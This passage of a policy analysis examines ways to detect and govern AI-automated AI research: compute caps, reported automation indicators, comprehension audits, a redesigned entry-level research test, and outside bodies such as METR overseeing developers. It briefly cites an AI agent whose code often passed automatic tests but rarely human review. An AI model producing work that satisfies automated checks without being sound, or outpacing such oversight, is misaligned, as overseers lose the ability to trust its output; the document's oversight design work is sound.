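Compute triggers are thus easy to compare and check, but they track the speed-up poorly, and the level of ability that a given amount of compute represents keeps changing. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes a proposal to restrict the research itself, by capping the compute that developers use for capabilities research and requiring a delay before they use a new model for AI research. Such a cap would limit one of the loop's main inputs, but inspectors would have to distinguish research from other uses of the same chips.

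### Reported indicators of automation

Developers could also report how far they have automated their own research. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for this, including these five:

| Indicator | What the developer would report | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Capital share | Computing as a percentage of research spending | Larger training runs also raise it |
| Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the computation needed for a given score | The cause may not be automation |
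| Use of computing | Division among training, experiments, internal AI use and customers | Firms may classify the same work differently |
| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run | Staff have to judge how much AI mattered |
| Permission lists | Actions AI may take without human approval | Practice may differ from the written rules |

Capital share depends on the workforce because researchers' pay is part of the calculation. A laboratory that spends $1 billion on researchers and $3 billion on computing for research has a capital share of 75%. If a bidding war doubles pay, the share falls to 60%. If pay stays the same but the laboratory triples its computing to train a larger model, the share rises to 90%. Either change can happen without any change in how much of the research AI does.

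Compute efficiency does not depend on a firm's payroll, but a single figure can be misleading because efficiency gains can vary with scale. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A developer that trained larger models could therefore report a big improvement in efficiency without discovering anything new.

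The share of important decisions that AI makes without people tracks the feared loop more closely, but it is easy to understate. If an AI system recommends how to divide computing among research teams and a manager accepts the plan unchanged, the firm can record the decision as human. Chan and colleagues propose that staff report whether they adopted an AI recommendation without significant changes, which would at least reveal such cases.

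These indicators track the speed-up better than any external test, but most of them show automation only after it has happened. They could also miss the decisive step if AI did everything except choose the research direction. The firm might then report nearly complete automation but little speed-up, and automating that last task would barely change the indicators even though it could greatly speed up progress.

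Outsiders can check the indicators only if the firm opens its records, and a firm that fears government intervention has a reason to underreport its automation. Comparing firms requires shared definitions, which would need updating as research changed. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations collect some of the data using a standard method, and that governments receive the more sensitive figures in confidence.

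Nobody has established what level of automation is dangerous. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI have published similar metrics but have not proposed levels at which these would trigger limits. They propose a test that would trigger limits, in which independent auditors would pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance. If those people did not understand it well enough, work on it would stop until they did. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything.

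In these audits, outsiders ask every firm the same question. The audits would detect people who remain essential to the output but no longer understand it, but they would not detect acceleration, because a laboratory could double its pace and still pass as long as its staff understood the output.

### Rewriting the entry-level test

Anthropic's 2025 threshold asked whether a model could "fully automate" an entry-level researcher's work "at Anthropic". A fixed version could use 20 projects, each designed to take an outside expert one working week. There would be four projects of each of these kinds:

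- Reproduce the main result of an unpublished paper from a description of its method.
- Find out why a training run failed, using its code and logs.
- Train a small model to a set score with half the usual computation.
- Pick the two most promising of ten research ideas and support the choice with small experiments.
- Design a test that separates stronger models from weaker ones.

The test would then replace each part of the original wording:

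| Part of the threshold | Original | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| Work | The job as it is now | 20 secret projects |
| People | Entry-level researchers at Anthropic | 40 outside researchers with one to two years' experience |
| Tools | Not stated | Software from December 2024 and an open-weight model from that year |
| Cost | Not stated | $15,000 per project, in 2026 dollars |
| Judges | Anthropic | Outside researchers who don't know who did the work |

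The budget comes from the METR employee's estimate that 3,200 hours of specialist work would cost at least $1 million, or about $310 an hour. At that rate, a week of work costs roughly $12,500, and another $2,500 for experiments brings the total to $15,000. The model gets the same amount for inference, experiments and failed attempts. Two experts would attempt each project, so the human record would take 1,600 hours and cost the organisers about $500,000 in labour, which they would pay only once.

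The pass mark is a compromise between failing capable models and passing weaker ones. Suppose the judges find 70% of the experts' work usable. If passing required usable work on 14 of the 20 projects, including at least one of each kind, a model exactly as good as the experts would fail about 40% of the time by chance. With a mark of 12, it would fail only about 13% of the time, but a model that succeeds on half of such projects would pass 24% of the time. The lower mark is better for an early warning because it misses fewer capable models.

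This test would not change if Anthropic doubled its salaries, hired better graduates or gave its staff new tools. Firms A and B, which disagreed about the same model in the earlier example, would get the same result. The model could still come within the budget if its running costs fell, as it should, since it would then be cheaper to use on a large scale. The test would also restore the early warning that Anthropic removed in February 2026.

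The fixed version loses most of what the original wording meant by "at Anthropic", because neither the outside experts nor the model knows the company's code, its abandoned experiments or which colleague to ask. This matters less for an entry-level researcher, who also arrives without that knowledge, than it would for the whole research staff. The fixed version also loses what "fully" meant, because 20 separate weeks do not show whether a model could hold the job for a year, remember what it learned and notice when its assignment had stopped making sense.

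Having to use 2024 tools would deter some participants, as the ban on AI did in METR's trial, but assigning the projects would at least stop people from withholding tasks. The organisers should collect the record soon, because people who have forgotten how to work without agents would set an artificially low standard.

### Drift and saturation

A fixed test is stable because it is not tied to the work of any actual laboratory, but this is also a limitation. Bodkin and colleagues cite interviews with 25 AI researchers, one of whom objected that the "more concrete your red line", the further it gets from the danger it is meant to represent. A score on 20 projects is easier to measure than an abstract threshold such as "AI is dramatically accelerating research", but unlike that threshold, it does not describe the danger itself.

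Two METR reports support this objection. *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI agent whose code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed human review. *Progress Report March–June 2026* (2026) found that agents could complete software projects that would take people days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, but were much weaker at strategic judgement. A fixed test made mostly of verifiable tasks would therefore tend to indicate that the threshold had been crossed before models could do the whole job.

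A fixed test could also trigger too late. If a developer used AI to generate and check thousands of small experiments, research could speed up even if no model could do a week of an entry-level researcher's work. The test would miss the speedup because its designers assumed that AI would do research the way people did in 2024.

Saturation adds to the difficulty. The METR employee expects that by mid-2027, if progress continues at the current rate, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will rule out dangerous capabilities. Harder tasks cost more and take longer to build, so models may master them before testers can use them. Commenters on that post suggest using problems that nobody has solved, whose answers can't be in the training data. Each problem would work only once, but testers could compare several models by giving it to all of them at the same time.

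Saturation is less damaging to a threshold than to a benchmark meant to rank models, because a threshold test only has to show whether a model has reached a given level. Once a model passes the entry-level test, the precautions should begin. Passing the entry-level mark in Anthropic's internal suite did not trigger such precautions. A fixed test works as a threshold only if the developer agrees in advance to what it will do when a model passes.

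Drift is a harder problem to solve. A warning that comes much too early costs money and makes people less likely to act on the next one, but one that comes too late is worse. No choice of tasks removes the risk of a mistimed warning, because nobody knows how automated research will work before it exists.

### Several measures and an outside body

The weaknesses of the candidates differ, which is the main argument for combining them:

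| Yardstick | Stable meaning | Comparable between firms | Tracks the speed-up | Outsiders can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tasks | Until solutions leak | Yes | Weakly | Yes, with access to the model |
| Time horizon | For one version of the test | Yes | Ability, but not its cause | Yes, with access to the model |
| Frozen outside panel | Yes | Yes | As well as its tasks do | Yes, if it publishes its work |
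| Public wages | Fairly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Training computation | No | Yes | No | Mostly |
| Reported indicators | Partly | With shared definitions | Best, but often late | Only with the firm's records |

How much it helps to combine measures depends on how many must agree. Suppose three measures, with independent errors, each detect 70% of real crossings and give a false alarm 10% of the time. If any one of them is enough to declare a crossing, together they detect 97% of real crossings but give false alarms 27% of the time. If two of the three must agree, they detect 78% and false alarms fall to 3%. If all three must agree, they detect only 34%.

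Real measures would perform worse than this because their errors are correlated. Fixed tasks, time horizons and capability indices all depend heavily on tasks with clear answers, so all three would overstate the abilities of a model that is unusually good at such tasks. Adding a fourth benchmark would help less than adding a different kind of evidence, such as a record of which decisions AI makes inside the firm.

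An outside body could weigh evidence that is hard to combine in a formula. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers work with METR to inform the public about AI-driven acceleration, the alignment of internal models and the firm's control over them. Bodkin and colleagues describe a stronger arrangement, in which governments would require licensed private regulators to verify that developers comply with the rules.

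An outside body that decides when a firm has crossed a threshold would need a legal right of access and the power to publish its reasons, or at least to give them in full to a regulator. OpenAI, for example, had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication and could have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions, but warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. When Anthropic redacted material, METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and say whether they relied on evidence it had to leave out.

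The outside body would also have to work quickly. METR published its view of Anthropic's July models only in November, five days before Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. By contrast, METR says a time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. A fixed test could therefore trigger temporary precautions as soon as a model passed it, and the outside body could take the following months to decide whether to keep them. The developer would have to produce evidence to have the precautions lifted, so it would no longer benefit from delay.
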